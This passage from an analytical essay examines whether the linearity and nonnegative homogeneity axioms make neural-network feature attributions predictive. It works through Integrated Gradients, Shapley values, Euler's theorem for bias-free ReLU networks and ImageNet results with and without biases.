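To see this, treat one term fᵢ(xᵢ) as a model by itself. It uses only feature i, so by sensitivity (b) every other feature gets zero. By completeness, feature i gets the whole change in output, fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove this step as a proposition. The constant c uses no features and adds nothing to any attribution. Linearity then allows us to add up the terms, so that

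aᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ).

This is exactly how much the output changes if someone resets feature i to its baseline value and leaves the others alone. (A later impossibility theorem needs only a version of linearity restricted to such feature-by-feature sums.)

For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂², with the input (3, 4) and the baseline (0, 1). The output is 22 and the attributions are (6, 15). Resetting x₁ lowers the output by 6, resetting x₂ lowers it by 15, and resetting both lowers it by 21. With 20 features, a person could use the 20 attributions to predict the output for each of the roughly one million ways to reset some of the features, without running the model.

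Linearity is essential to this result. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe an alternative that gives nothing to unused features and divides the change in output equally among the rest. It is complete and treats interchangeable features alike, but it isn't linear. In the example it gives each feature 10.5, so a reader would expect far too large a drop from resetting x₁. Kumar and colleagues criticize additivity but concede that it "seems necessary" for attributions based on game theory to give meaningful quantities for an additive model. Hesse and colleagues could cite this as their best evidence for linearity, though the prediction comes from three axioms together.

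The prediction also has limits. A list of attributions doesn't show whether the model is additive, so the reader has to learn this elsewhere. Even in an additive model, the attributions predict only what happens when features return to their baselines. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² in a population where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so relative to the average, x gets an attribution of 2. The person might take this as a reason to raise x further, but 2 is already the highest possible score, and raising x to 2 would lower the score to 1.

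Few networks are additive, but a smooth model is approximately linear, and so approximately additive, over a short enough distance. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use this to extend the result. They split a smooth model into its linear approximation at some point x₀ and a remainder. Linearity lets them treat the two parts separately, and for any method that satisfies the three axioms,

aᵢ = (slope in feature i at x₀) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + (attribution of the remainder).

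If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the attributions of the remainder together have a size of at most LdM/2. Here d is the number of features, M is the greatest curvature of the model, and L measures how much the attributions can change when the model's outputs change. When the curvature is small, all such methods therefore roughly agree with Input×Gradient, adjusted for the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau reject completeness and sensitivity (b) because of this lack of freedom. For someone who wants predictions, the agreement is useful because the slopes of a nearly linear model predict its responses well.

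This may not cover much in practice. An image may have more than a hundred thousand features, which makes the bound large. ReLU networks also have kinks, where the curvature isn't defined. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose smoothing the kinks and then reducing the smoothing to zero, but the curvature at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, so the bound becomes useless.

### Which methods satisfy the axioms

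For models that aren't additive, the three axioms restrict the attributions but don't fully determine them. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) show in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that if a method satisfies linearity and sensitivity (b), a feature's attribution depends only on the input, the baseline and the model's slope in that feature. If two models have the same slope in feature i everywhere, their difference doesn't depend on feature i, so sensitivity (b) requires feature i's attribution for the difference to be zero. By linearity, feature i then gets the same attribution in both models.

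A theorem from economics is more specific. In a cost-sharing problem, several departments each demand some amount of a service, and a rule must divide the total cost among them. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that additive rules are sums of path methods. A path method follows a route γ from the baseline to the input. At each small step, it multiplies each feature's slope by the distance that the feature moves, and it adds the result to that feature's attribution:

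aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

Integrated Gradients follows the straight path from the baseline to the actual input. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, changes one feature at a time from its baseline value to its actual value and averages the results over all possible orders. In an earlier working paper, Friedman describes every additive rule that assigns nothing to an irrelevant participant as a weighted average of path methods, possibly over infinitely many paths.

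Sundararajan and colleagues applied this theorem to networks, but Lundstrom and colleagues found that its assumptions don't hold there. In Friedman's setting, costs never fall when demand rises, and no one gets a negative bill. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. But if they can be negative, nothing excludes routes that double back.

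Linearity, completeness and sensitivity (b) allow absurd attributions even for a simple product. For the model x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), suppose the route first goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then straight to (1, 1). The loop gives −1 to x₁ and +1 to x₂, and the straight part gives ½ to each. The attributions are therefore (−½, 1½), which sum to the output, 1. But x₁ gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output in the square. Each further loop shifts another unit from x₁ to x₂.

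Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which rules out negative attributions like the one for x₁ here. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy all four axioms are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never double back. They leave open whether every method that satisfies the other three axioms is an average of path methods.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy even the repaired set of axioms, yet they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives (½, ½), because whichever feature changes last raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result "somewhat subjective".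 The result (1, 0) fits the effect of slight increases, since only an increase in x₁ raises the output. But resetting either feature to 0 brings the output to 0, so in this respect the features are equally important, which fits (½, ½).

To single out Integrated Gradients, one therefore needs still more axioms. Symmetry preservation, which Sundararajan and colleagues used for this purpose, isn't enough even among methods with a single route. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a route can be straight when two features share the same input and baseline values, as symmetry requires, and bend otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that several other combinations are enough:

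- **Affine scale invariance and symmetry preservation**, among methods that follow a single route without doubling back. Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions alone.
- **Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality.** Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features. With a zero baseline, each attribution must then be proportional to the feature's value.
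- **Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) and symmetric monotonicity**, with a small adjustment for ReLU networks. Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions per unit of distance moved. If one feature's slope is never greater than another's, its attribution per unit can't be greater either.
- **A rule for products of powers**, together with linearity and a continuity condition. The rule divides the output in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, x₁ gets 100/101 of the output and x₂ gets 1/101, whereas the Shapley value gives each half.

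According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's summary, linearity is the only assumption that all the characterizations share. But of the listed axioms, symmetric monotonicity has the clearest connection with predicting responses. If x₁ has a greater attribution per unit than x₂, the output must respond more steeply to x₁ than to x₂ somewhere between the baseline and the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and they expect axioms suited to other uses to favor other methods.

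### The objection from game theory

Linearity came into attribution partly from cooperative game theory. A cooperative game specifies how much each group of players could earn together. The Shapley value divides the total by giving each player the average of what they add over all orders in which the players could join. It is the only division that satisfies three axioms: players with identical contributions get equal shares, players who contribute nothing get nothing, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in the two games. To explain a model, researchers treat its features as the players and treat the model's output when only some features are known as the earnings of that group of features.

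The third axiom, additivity, has long had critics. Kumar and colleagues quote a 1994 textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, which calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The objection is that adding two games together has no especially clear meaning. Business partners, for instance, might divide the profits of two ventures differently if they negotiated over both at once rather than separately, and this wouldn't obviously be a mistake. If additivity is there mainly to make the solution unique, then uniqueness is little reason to favor the Shapley value.

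This objection is weaker for networks than for games, because averages of networks and differences between logits are common, and their outputs are sums. But this reply depends on what counts as the earnings. Some statisticians have used the Shapley value to divide up R², the share of the variation in the data that a regression accounts for. The R² of an average of two models is generally not the average of their R² values, so Shapley values for R² can be additive over games without being linear over models.

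*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the Shapley value can be derived without assuming additivity, by replacing it with strong positivity, a condition on how shares depend on contributions, and keeping the other axioms. It also shows that the axioms need to be applied only to a given game's subgames and their combinations, not to all games. Someone who doubts additivity as an axiom may therefore still have to accept it as a consequence of other axioms. This answers the charge that additivity is arbitrary, but it doesn't make the attributions more predictive.

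### A model that multiplies its features

Kumar and colleagues' other objection, about prediction, is that Shapley values are as uninformative for non-additive models as equal shares are for linear ones. For example, the model F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ outputs 1 at the input (0.1, 10), and the baseline is (0, 0). On the line from baseline to input, the slope in x₁ rises from 0 to 10 and averages 5, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ an attribution of 0.1 · 5 = 0.5. The slope in x₂ rises from 0 to 0.1 and averages 0.05, so x₂ gets 10 · 0.05 = 0.5. The Shapley values are the same. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods always agree when the function is the sum of an additive function and a multilinear one (a sum of products in which each feature appears at most once), and that for every other function they sometimes disagree.

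The slopes at the input are 10 and 0.1, so raising x₁ by 0.1 doubles the output to 2, while raising x₂ by 0.1 increases it only to 1.01. The equal attributions don't reflect this hundredfold difference. They don't predict the effect of a reset either, since resetting either feature lowers the output by 1, not 0.5. No complete method could predict both drops, because they sum to 2 and the attributions must sum to 1. More generally, Kumar and colleagues show that in a product of d independent features that each average zero, every feature has a Shapley value of 1/d of the output, even if one has a far larger value than the others.

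A reader who knows the feature values can get some information about the slopes from the attributions. Dividing each attribution by the distance its feature moved gives 5 and 0.05, which have the same hundredfold ratio as the slopes. The equal attributions are also consistent with the effect of percentage changes, since raising either feature by 10% raises the output by 10%. So a reader who has equal absolute changes in mind would misread the attributions, but one who thinks in percentages would not.

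The equal split can be derived without linearity. If we measure x₁ in tenths and x₂ in tens, the input becomes (1, 1) and the model is still the product of its two features. Symmetry then gives the features equal attributions, completeness makes each attribution 0.5, and affine scale invariance ensures that the change of units doesn't affect them. Equal shares, a nonlinear alternative, also gives each feature 0.5, so dropping linearity would lose the predictions about additive models without gaining any about products.

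### Linear attributions as weighted sums of outputs

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show what linearity implies almost by itself. They consider continuous models whose features all lie between 0 and 1. They also require the method to be continuous, in the sense that if a sequence of models approaches F and the largest gap between their outputs and F's shrinks to zero, the attributions must approach those of F. The attribution of feature j at the input x then has the form

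aⱼ = ∫ F(y) dμⱼ,ₓ(y).

The symbol μⱼ,ₓ stands for positive and negative weights spread over the possible inputs y. Each attribution is a sum of the model's outputs at these inputs, multiplied by the weights. The weights can depend on the feature and on the input x, but not on the model.

This is an application of the Riesz–Markov representation theorem. To see roughly why it holds, we can cut the input space into many small boxes and approximate the model by a function that is constant on each box. This function is a sum with one term per box, and each term is the model's output on the box times a function that is 1 on the box and 0 elsewhere. The attribution of that 0-or-1 function is the box's weight. By linearity, the attribution of the approximation is the sum of the outputs times the weights. As the boxes shrink, by continuity, this sum converges to the integral.

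The Shapley value for two features is an example that uses only four inputs:

a₁ = ½F(x₁, x₂) − ½F(x′₁, x₂) + ½F(x₁, x′₂) − ½F(x′₁, x′₂)

In another example, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau work out in detail, the attribution of x₁ is the average output over all values of x₂, with x₁ at its actual value. This does predict the average output if someone keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ at random. But the prediction comes from the choice of weights, and linearity allows any weights, including zero everywhere and weights that are easy to misread. For the model F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ at (0.2, 0.8), this averaging method gives 0.2 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂, although the output doesn't depend on x₂. A reader can discover this only by comparing the attributions for several inputs and noticing that x₂ always gets 0.5.

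Integrated Gradients, Gradient and Input×Gradient are all linear, but none is continuous in the required sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Their attributions depend on the model's slopes, which can change a lot while its outputs barely change. For example, adding the ripple 0.01 · sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes no output by more than 0.01. But on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ripple has a slope of 100 in x₁ and −100 in x₂, so it raises the Integrated Gradients attribution of x₁ by 100 and lowers that of x₂ by 100. The Gradient and Input×Gradient attributions change by the same amounts at (1, 1).

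## Nonnegative homogeneity: what it says and what it predicts

Nonnegative homogeneity concerns a changed input, so it looks closer than linearity to the first premise of the 2021 argument. The only change it covers is multiplying every feature by the same number.

### One name for two properties

Hesse and colleagues use the name for a property of models and for a property of attribution methods. A model F is nonnegatively homogeneous if

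F(αx) = α · F(x) for every input x and every α ≥ 0.

An attribution method A is nonnegatively homogeneous if it satisfies the 2021 axiom, A(F, αx, αx′) = α · A(F, x, x′), for every model F.

The condition on models concerns outputs and doesn't mention explanations. The condition on methods concerns attributions and doesn't require F to scale.

Neither property guarantees the other. The method that gives every feature zero satisfies the axiom even on models that don't scale with their input. The network F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) does scale with its input, but the Gradient method violates the axiom on it. Its attributions are (2, −1) at both (2, 1) and (4, 2), while the axiom requires (4, −2) at the second point. A reader can predict constant attributions as easily as doubled ones, so the axiom isn't the only regularity that makes attributions predictable.

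The restriction to α ≥ 0 matters because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged but sets negative ones to 0. For example, the output of F at (−2, −1) is 0, not −3, the negative of its output at (2, 1). Setting α = 0 in the definition also shows that a zero input gives a zero output.

A model is homogeneous of degree k if F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for every positive α. The product x₁x₂ has degree 2, so doubling both features quadruples the output. Its Integrated Gradients attributions from the zero baseline also quadruple, which violates the axiom. But someone who knows that the degree is 2 can predict the outputs and attributions exactly. Predictability is therefore no reason to prefer degree 1 to degree 2.

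### Why a network without biases scales

A typical layer takes a list of numbers z, forms weighted sums Wz, adds constants b called biases, and applies ReLU. Without the biases, the layer computes ReLU(Wz). If we multiply z by α, every weighted sum is multiplied by α. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which sums are positive, so ReLU keeps the same sums and sets the rest to zero. The layer's output is therefore also multiplied by α, and it becomes the next layer's input. Repeating this argument for every layer gives F(αx) = αF(x).

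*Net2Net* (2025) applies this proof to a network that removes noise from photographs. It also calls the network's action strictly linear, which is too strong, since a network such as F is nonnegatively homogeneous but not linear.

A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into linear regions, and in each one its output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Taimeskhanov and Garreau note that the constant is zero if there are no biases. Without biases, scaling an input x by a positive α also leaves the same units switched on, so x and αx lie in the same region. Each region is therefore a wedge or cone with its tip at zero.

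Hesse and colleagues extend the proof to other common components. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, scales in the same way. So does pooling that takes the average or maximum of neighboring values. But not every activation function (the nonlinear function in each layer) scales this way. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Heckel and Krahmer, 2023) proves that if every bias-free network using a given continuous activation function scales, that function must be a straight line on each side of zero, which excludes the sigmoid, for example.

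They also examine how much a network can still represent without biases. With two hidden layers, it can approximate any continuous homogeneous function of degree 1 as closely as desired, relative to the length of the input. One hidden layer isn't enough, because for some functions the error of any one-hidden-layer ReLU network, however wide, reaches at least about 35% of the input's length. For bias-free networks, this limit arises because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so with one hidden layer F(x) − F(−x) is always a weighted sum of the features. Removing the biases therefore restricts a deep network to homogeneous functions of degree 1, but in principle it can still approximate all the continuous ones.

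### From scaling to a single gradient

Hesse and colleagues' main theorem follows from the definition by elementary calculus. Suppose that F is nonnegatively homogeneous and has slopes at x.

1. **The slopes are the same along the ray.** Differentiate both sides of F(αx) = αF(x) with respect to xᵢ. The left side gives α times the slope at αx, and the right side gives α times the slope at x. Dividing by α shows that the two slopes are equal.
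2. **Input×Gradient sums to the output.** Differentiate the same equation with respect to α instead. The left side gives the sum of xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(αx) over all features, and the right side gives F(x). Setting α = 1 gives Euler's theorem: Σ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x) = F(x).
3. **Integrated Gradients reduces to Input×Gradient.** The line from the zero baseline to x consists of the points αx with α between 0 and 1, so aᵢ = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(αx) dα. By step 1, the slope in the integral is constant, and aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x).

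The attributions must then scale by α too, because at αx each feature is α times as large and its slope is unchanged. *RiskTrace* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to financial risk, explains Euler's theorem geometrically. The tangent plane to the graph of F at x passes through the origin, so its height at x is a sum of one term per feature, with no constant term.

For a model of degree k, the slopes at αx are αᵏ⁻¹ times the slopes at x. The integral of αᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so Integrated Gradients equals Input×Gradient divided by k. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the model (x₁ + x₂)³, which has degree 3, at the input (5, 1). The output is 216 and both slopes are 108, so Input×Gradient gives (540, 108). Dividing by 3 gives (180, 36), which sums to 216 and matches the Integrated Gradients result they report.

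Part of this was already known in explainability research. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) divides a network's output among its features using a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and slopes at a nearby point. Expanding around a point where the output is zero usually leaves a remainder that belongs to no single feature. For a ReLU network without biases, the paper chooses a point εx with ε close to zero, which lies in the same linear region as x, so there is no remainder. The scores are then the slopes times the feature values, and they sum to the output. The paper interprets a high score as meaning that the feature is present and that the model reacts to it. Hesse and colleagues added the link to Integrated Gradients and the extension to other degrees of homogeneity.

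The link to Integrated Gradients also has a close precedent in finance. Banks divide the capital they hold against losses among their business units. One method, the Euler allocation, multiplies each unit's position by the slope of the risk measure with respect to that position. Integrated Gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method from economics. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025) describes the Euler allocation as the special case of Aumann–Shapley in which the risk measure is differentiable and homogeneous of degree 1. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) likewise applies the Euler principle to risk measures that are homogeneous of degree 1. In this literature, homogeneity is a condition on the quantity to be divided, and the scaling of the shares follows from it.

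The derivation fails where slopes don't exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The two features are equal all along the line from the baseline, so every point on it lies on a kink and Integrated Gradients is undefined. In a bias-free network, if x lies on a kink, so does the whole ray from zero through x. When a network has biases, the line will often cross a kink at only a single point, which doesn't affect the integral. *RiskTrace* handles undefined slopes by allowing any mixture of the slopes on the two sides of the kink, which are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the example. Every mixture gives attributions that sum to the output, 1, as Euler's theorem requires, but different mixtures divide that total differently between the features.

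### What a reader can predict

Suppose someone knows that F is nonnegatively homogeneous and that at (2, 1) its output is 3 and its attributions are (4, −1). They can work out that at (20, 10) the output is 30 and the attributions are (40, −10), and that at (0.2, 0.1) they are 0.3 and (0.4, −0.1). They can do this for every point on the ray from the origin through (2, 1), however distant, without running the network. On Woodward's account, someone who has such a rule has some understanding of the model.

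However, the reader needs only one output and the knowledge that F scales to predict other outputs. The attributions help predict only further attributions.

The prediction also covers very few changes. For a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, there are 10,000 independent directions in which an experimenter could change the input, and the ray is one of them. Homogeneity doesn't constrain what happens when a single feature changes. For example, compare F with the network

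H(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 10 · ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Both networks are bias-free. At (2, 1) the added term is zero, and it stays zero nearby, so they have the same outputs, slopes and attributions along the whole ray. But if x₂ rises from 1 to 5 while x₁ stays at 2, F outputs 0 and H outputs 30. The axiom holds for both, so it can't help a reader tell them apart.

Whether the ray is worth predicting depends on what the features mean. If zero stands for black, scaling an image makes it brighter or darker. If the developers have subtracted the average color from each pixel, scaling changes the contrast around that average. In some tasks, the problem itself requires the output to scale with the input. Bamberger and colleagues consider reconstructing a signal from linear measurements, as in some medical scans. Doubling the signal doubles the measurements, so an ideal reconstruction must double when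 its input doubles. But Hesse and colleagues also apply their method to a medical survey with 118 features in one-hot form, where each category has a feature that is 1 if it applies to the person and 0 if not. Doubling these features produces an input that doesn't describe any person, so even a correct prediction of the network's output may be of no use to a doctor.

In a nonnegatively homogeneous classifier, scaling the input by a positive α multiplies every logit by α, so the label with the highest score stays the same. The softmax probabilities can change, so Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that a softmax classifier's output doesn't change with contrast holds only for the chosen label. For example, if two labels have logits 2 and 1, the leading label has a probability of about 73%. Doubling the input changes the logits to 4 and 2 and raises that probability to about 88%.

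### How far away the next label is

Homogeneity has one consequence for changes in other directions. If a small change e switches the label of x, then αe switches the label of αx for any α > 0, because multiplying the input by α multiplies every score by α and leaves the highest score highest. So the smallest change that switches the label doubles in size when the input doubles.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, study this smallest change, which they call the network's adversarial robustness at x. They wanted to explain why the slope maps of more robust networks look more like the images themselves. Let D(x) be the lead of the winning label over its nearest rival. If the slopes of D stayed constant, the distance to a tie would be

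D(x) / (length of the list of slopes),

where the length is the square root of the sum of squares. Etmann and colleagues call this the linearized robustness. If the scores are homogeneous, Euler's theorem allows us to replace D(x) with the sum of each feature times its slope. The ratio then equals the length of x times the cosine of the angle between x and the list of slopes, ignoring the sign. They call this quantity the alignment. For images of the same length, a slope map that points in nearly the same direction as the image therefore goes with greater linearized robustness.

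For example, let the lead be F, so that D(2, 1) = 3. The slopes (2, −1) have length √5, so the distance to the nearest tie is 3/√5, or about 1.34. That tie is at (0.8, 1.6), where 2x₁ − x₂ is zero.

Ordinary networks have biases, and Etmann and colleagues derive the correction:

F(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σ bₖ · ∂F/∂bₖ.

The last sum adds up each bias times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. It is constant within a linear region and equals the output minus the sum of the Input×Gradient attributions.

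They tested how closely alignment follows robustness in networks with biases. They trained 16 networks on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and fine-tuned an image classifier, ResNet-50, on photographs from ImageNet. They varied the strength of a penalty on steep slopes to make some networks more robust than others, then attacked each network on 1,000 images. On ImageNet, the networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose at first but leveled off around the point where the biases began to account for more of the lead.

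For individual images, alignment and linearized robustness were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet, so alignment was no guide to how easily a single photograph's label would change. Linearized robustness, which uses the actual lead and doesn't require homogeneity, correlated strongly with the distances that the attacks found on both datasets. Homogeneity explains why the slope maps of robust networks look the way they do, but these networks' responses could be predicted without it.

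### The conflict with completeness

The link between attributions and outputs that was missing from the 2021 argument is completeness. If we combine it with homogeneity, the axiom about methods does say something about models. Take a complete method and the zero baseline. At the input αx, the attributions sum to F(αx) − F(0). If the method is homogeneous, they must also sum to α times their total at x, which is α(F(x) − F(0)). Therefore

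F(αx) − F(0) = α(F(x) − F(0)).

A complete method can satisfy the axiom only on models whose output scales with the input once we subtract the output at zero. A constant added to the final output doesn't prevent this. For instance, 2x₁ − x₂ + 7 isn't nonnegatively homogeneous by Hesse and colleagues' definition, but its Integrated Gradients attributions from a zero baseline are (2x₁, −x₂), which scale with the input. Hesse and colleagues remove the bias of every layer, although they could have kept the last one for this purpose.

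Biases inside the network are another matter. Let

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1).

At (2, 1) the output is 2. On the line from zero to (2, 1), the sum inside ReLU is 3α − 1, which is negative for the first third. The average slopes are therefore two thirds of (2, −1), and Integrated Gradients gives attributions of (8/3, −2/3). At (4, 2) the sum is 6α − 1, which is negative only for the first sixth, so the average slopes are five sixths of (2, −1) and the attributions are (20/3, −5/3).

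| Input | Output of B | Integrated Gradients | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 1) | 2 | (8/3, −2/3) | (4, −1) |
| (4, 2) | 5 | (20/3, −5/3) | (8, −2) |

Doubling the attributions at (2, 1) would give (16/3, −4/3), which sum to 4, but the output at (4, 2) is 5. Integrated Gradients violates the axiom here because its attributions sum to the model's output, which does not double. Input×Gradient attributions do double between these two inputs, but they sum to 3 and 6, while the outputs are 2 and 5. The difference is due to the bias of −1, as Etmann and colleagues' formula predicts. Input×Gradient also fails to scale closer to zero, since at (0.2, 0.1) the unit is off and every attribution is zero.

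If the axiom must hold for every model, no complete method satisfies it. Hesse and colleagues avoid the contradiction by defining their method, X-Gradient, only for nonnegatively homogeneous networks, and their proof that it satisfies the axiom uses that homogeneity. In effect, the axiom is a requirement on the model, whose output must scale with its input.

This helps the 2021 argument by showing how nonnegative homogeneity can describe a form of predictability in the model, which linearity by itself didn't. But it also hurts the argument, because a reason to want predictable models isn't yet a reason to want an attribution method with a certain property. If we have to explain B as it is, a method whose attributions scaled would be worse than one whose attributions didn't. A defender could keep the axiom by giving up completeness, but would then lose the connection that made scaled attributions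 informative about outputs.

### Where zero lies

Whether a model is homogeneous depends on which input counts as zero, which is often a matter of convention. If a model takes a temperature in Celsius and outputs it in Celsius, its output doubles when its input doubles from 10 to 20. If it takes the same temperatures in Fahrenheit but still outputs Celsius, its input goes from 50 to 68 while its output doubles, so it is no longer homogeneous.

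The same thing happens to F if we subtract 1 from both features before they enter the network. Writing u₁ and u₂ for the new features, the network needs a bias to give the same outputs as before:

F = ReLU(2u₁ − u₂ + 1).

The old input (2, 1) becomes (1, 0), and the output is still 3. At (2, 0), twice the new input, the output is 5, whereas nonnegative homogeneity would require 6. Input×Gradient gave (4, −1) before and now gives (2, 0), as does Integrated Gradients with the new zero as its baseline. The second feature has lost its negative attribution only because its value is now 0. This is an extreme case of the problem with the zero baseline that Hesse and colleagues concede.

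Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated the effect on a digit classifier. They trained it on pixels between 0 and 1, then made a copy for pixels between −1 and 0 by adjusting the first layer's biases. The two networks had the same weights, outputs and accuracy (98.3%). Gradient produced identical maps for both, but Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline did not. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also produced identical maps, because black was 0 for the first network and −1 for the second. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, again without changing any output. The checkerboard appeared in the maps from Input×Gradient and from Integrated Gradients with either baseline, since neither baseline included the checkerboard shift.

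They conclude that attribution methods should be unaffected by such shifts. Homogeneity depends on both the network and how its inputs are coded. Two networks can respond identically to every digit even though only one has an output that scales with its input. One repair would be to measure scaling from the baseline instead of from zero, by checking what happens when every feature moves twice as far from its baseline value. A shift doesn't affect this version of homogeneity as long as the baseline shifts too.

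Sundararajan and Najmi make the general requirement an axiom, affine scale invariance. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's notation, let T replace one feature xᵢ with cxᵢ + d, where c isn't zero. An attribution method A satisfies the axiom if

A(F, x, x′) = A(F∘T⁻¹, T(x), T(x′)).

F∘T⁻¹ converts the feature back to its old units and then applies F. The attributions must stay the same because only the description of the input has changed. With nonnegative homogeneity, by contrast, the model stays the same and the input itself changes, so the output can change.

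Integrated Gradients satisfies affine scale invariance for networks with or without biases. Input×Gradient satisfies it for changes of scale but not for shifts of the zero point. If we measure a length in centimeters instead of meters, the feature becomes a hundred times larger and its slope a hundred times smaller, so their product is unchanged. A shift changes the feature but not the slope, so the product changes. X-Gradient has the same weakness, and a shift will generally also take the network out of the class for which Hesse and colleagues define the method.

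Affine scale invariance also leads to a version of homogeneity that doesn't conflict with completeness. Suppose that F is nonnegatively homogeneous and that we change the units so that every feature and baseline value is multiplied by a positive α. The adjusted model at an input y is F(y/α), which equals F(y)/α. By affine scale invariance, the attributions of F/α at αx are the attributions of F at x. By linearity, the attributions of F/α are those of F divided by α. Putting the two together gives

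A(F, αx, αx′) = α · A(F, x, x′).

If a method satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, its attributions must therefore scale with the input on every nonnegatively homogeneous model. For example, the Shapley value for ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) with a zero baseline is (3.5, −0.5) at (2, 1) and (7, −1) at (4, 2), although it disagrees with Integrated Gradients at both points. These two older axioms already imply nonnegative homogeneity on homogeneous models, and on most other models a complete method can't satisfy it.

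## Networks built to be homogeneous

Developers can make most ReLU classifiers nonnegatively homogeneous by leaving out the biases. If the axiom is in effect a requirement on the model, its value depends on how much this reduces accuracy and what a reader gains from it.

### The cost in accuracy

In 2021, Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as right if the correct label is among the five with the highest scores. The last two columns give the average relative difference between Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

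| Network | Top-5 accuracy, biases | Top-5 accuracy, no biases | Difference, biases | Difference, no biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy from removing biases marginal. This is fair for AlexNet and VGG16, but ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.44% to 8.88%, an increase of about a fifth. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients agree in the networks without biases, as the theorem requires, apart from the error in approximating the integral. They differ so much in networks with biases that Input×Gradient can't replace Integrated Gradients there.

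The ResNet-50 in this comparison is a variant without batch normalization, a common type of layer that keeps the values inside a network in a moderate range. In a trained network, a batch normalization layer multiplies each value by one fixed number and adds another, so it contains a bias. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024), a later benchmark, reports separate results for removing batch normalization and then the remaining biases. The standard ResNet-50 put the correct label first for 76.12% of the images. Without batch normalization the figure was 75.81%, and with the remaining biases also removed it was 73.51%.

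Developers usually can't make a trained network homogeneous by just deleting its biases. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) reports that deleting them destroys the performance of most modern image classifiers, and that all the classifiers affected use batch normalization. The paper's remedy, shrinking the biases to zero during further training, works but produces a different network from the original.

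### Attributions with and without biases

Hesse and colleagues tested the attributions by blurring more and more of each image, starting with the features with the lowest attributions, and recording the logit of the correct label. If the attributions rank the features well, the logit should stay high. On the bias-free AlexNet, Input×Gradient with one gradient evaluation and Integrated Gradients with 128 both scored 7.38, compared with 3.87 for Gradient and 3.81 for a random ranking. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients also scored the same or nearly the same on three other masking tests, although Gradient did slightly better than both on one of them.

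This is evidence that bias-free networks allow good attributions to be computed with little compute, but not that the attributions are better. Integrated Gradients scored 7.57 on the ordinary AlexNet, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because logits from different networks can have different scales.

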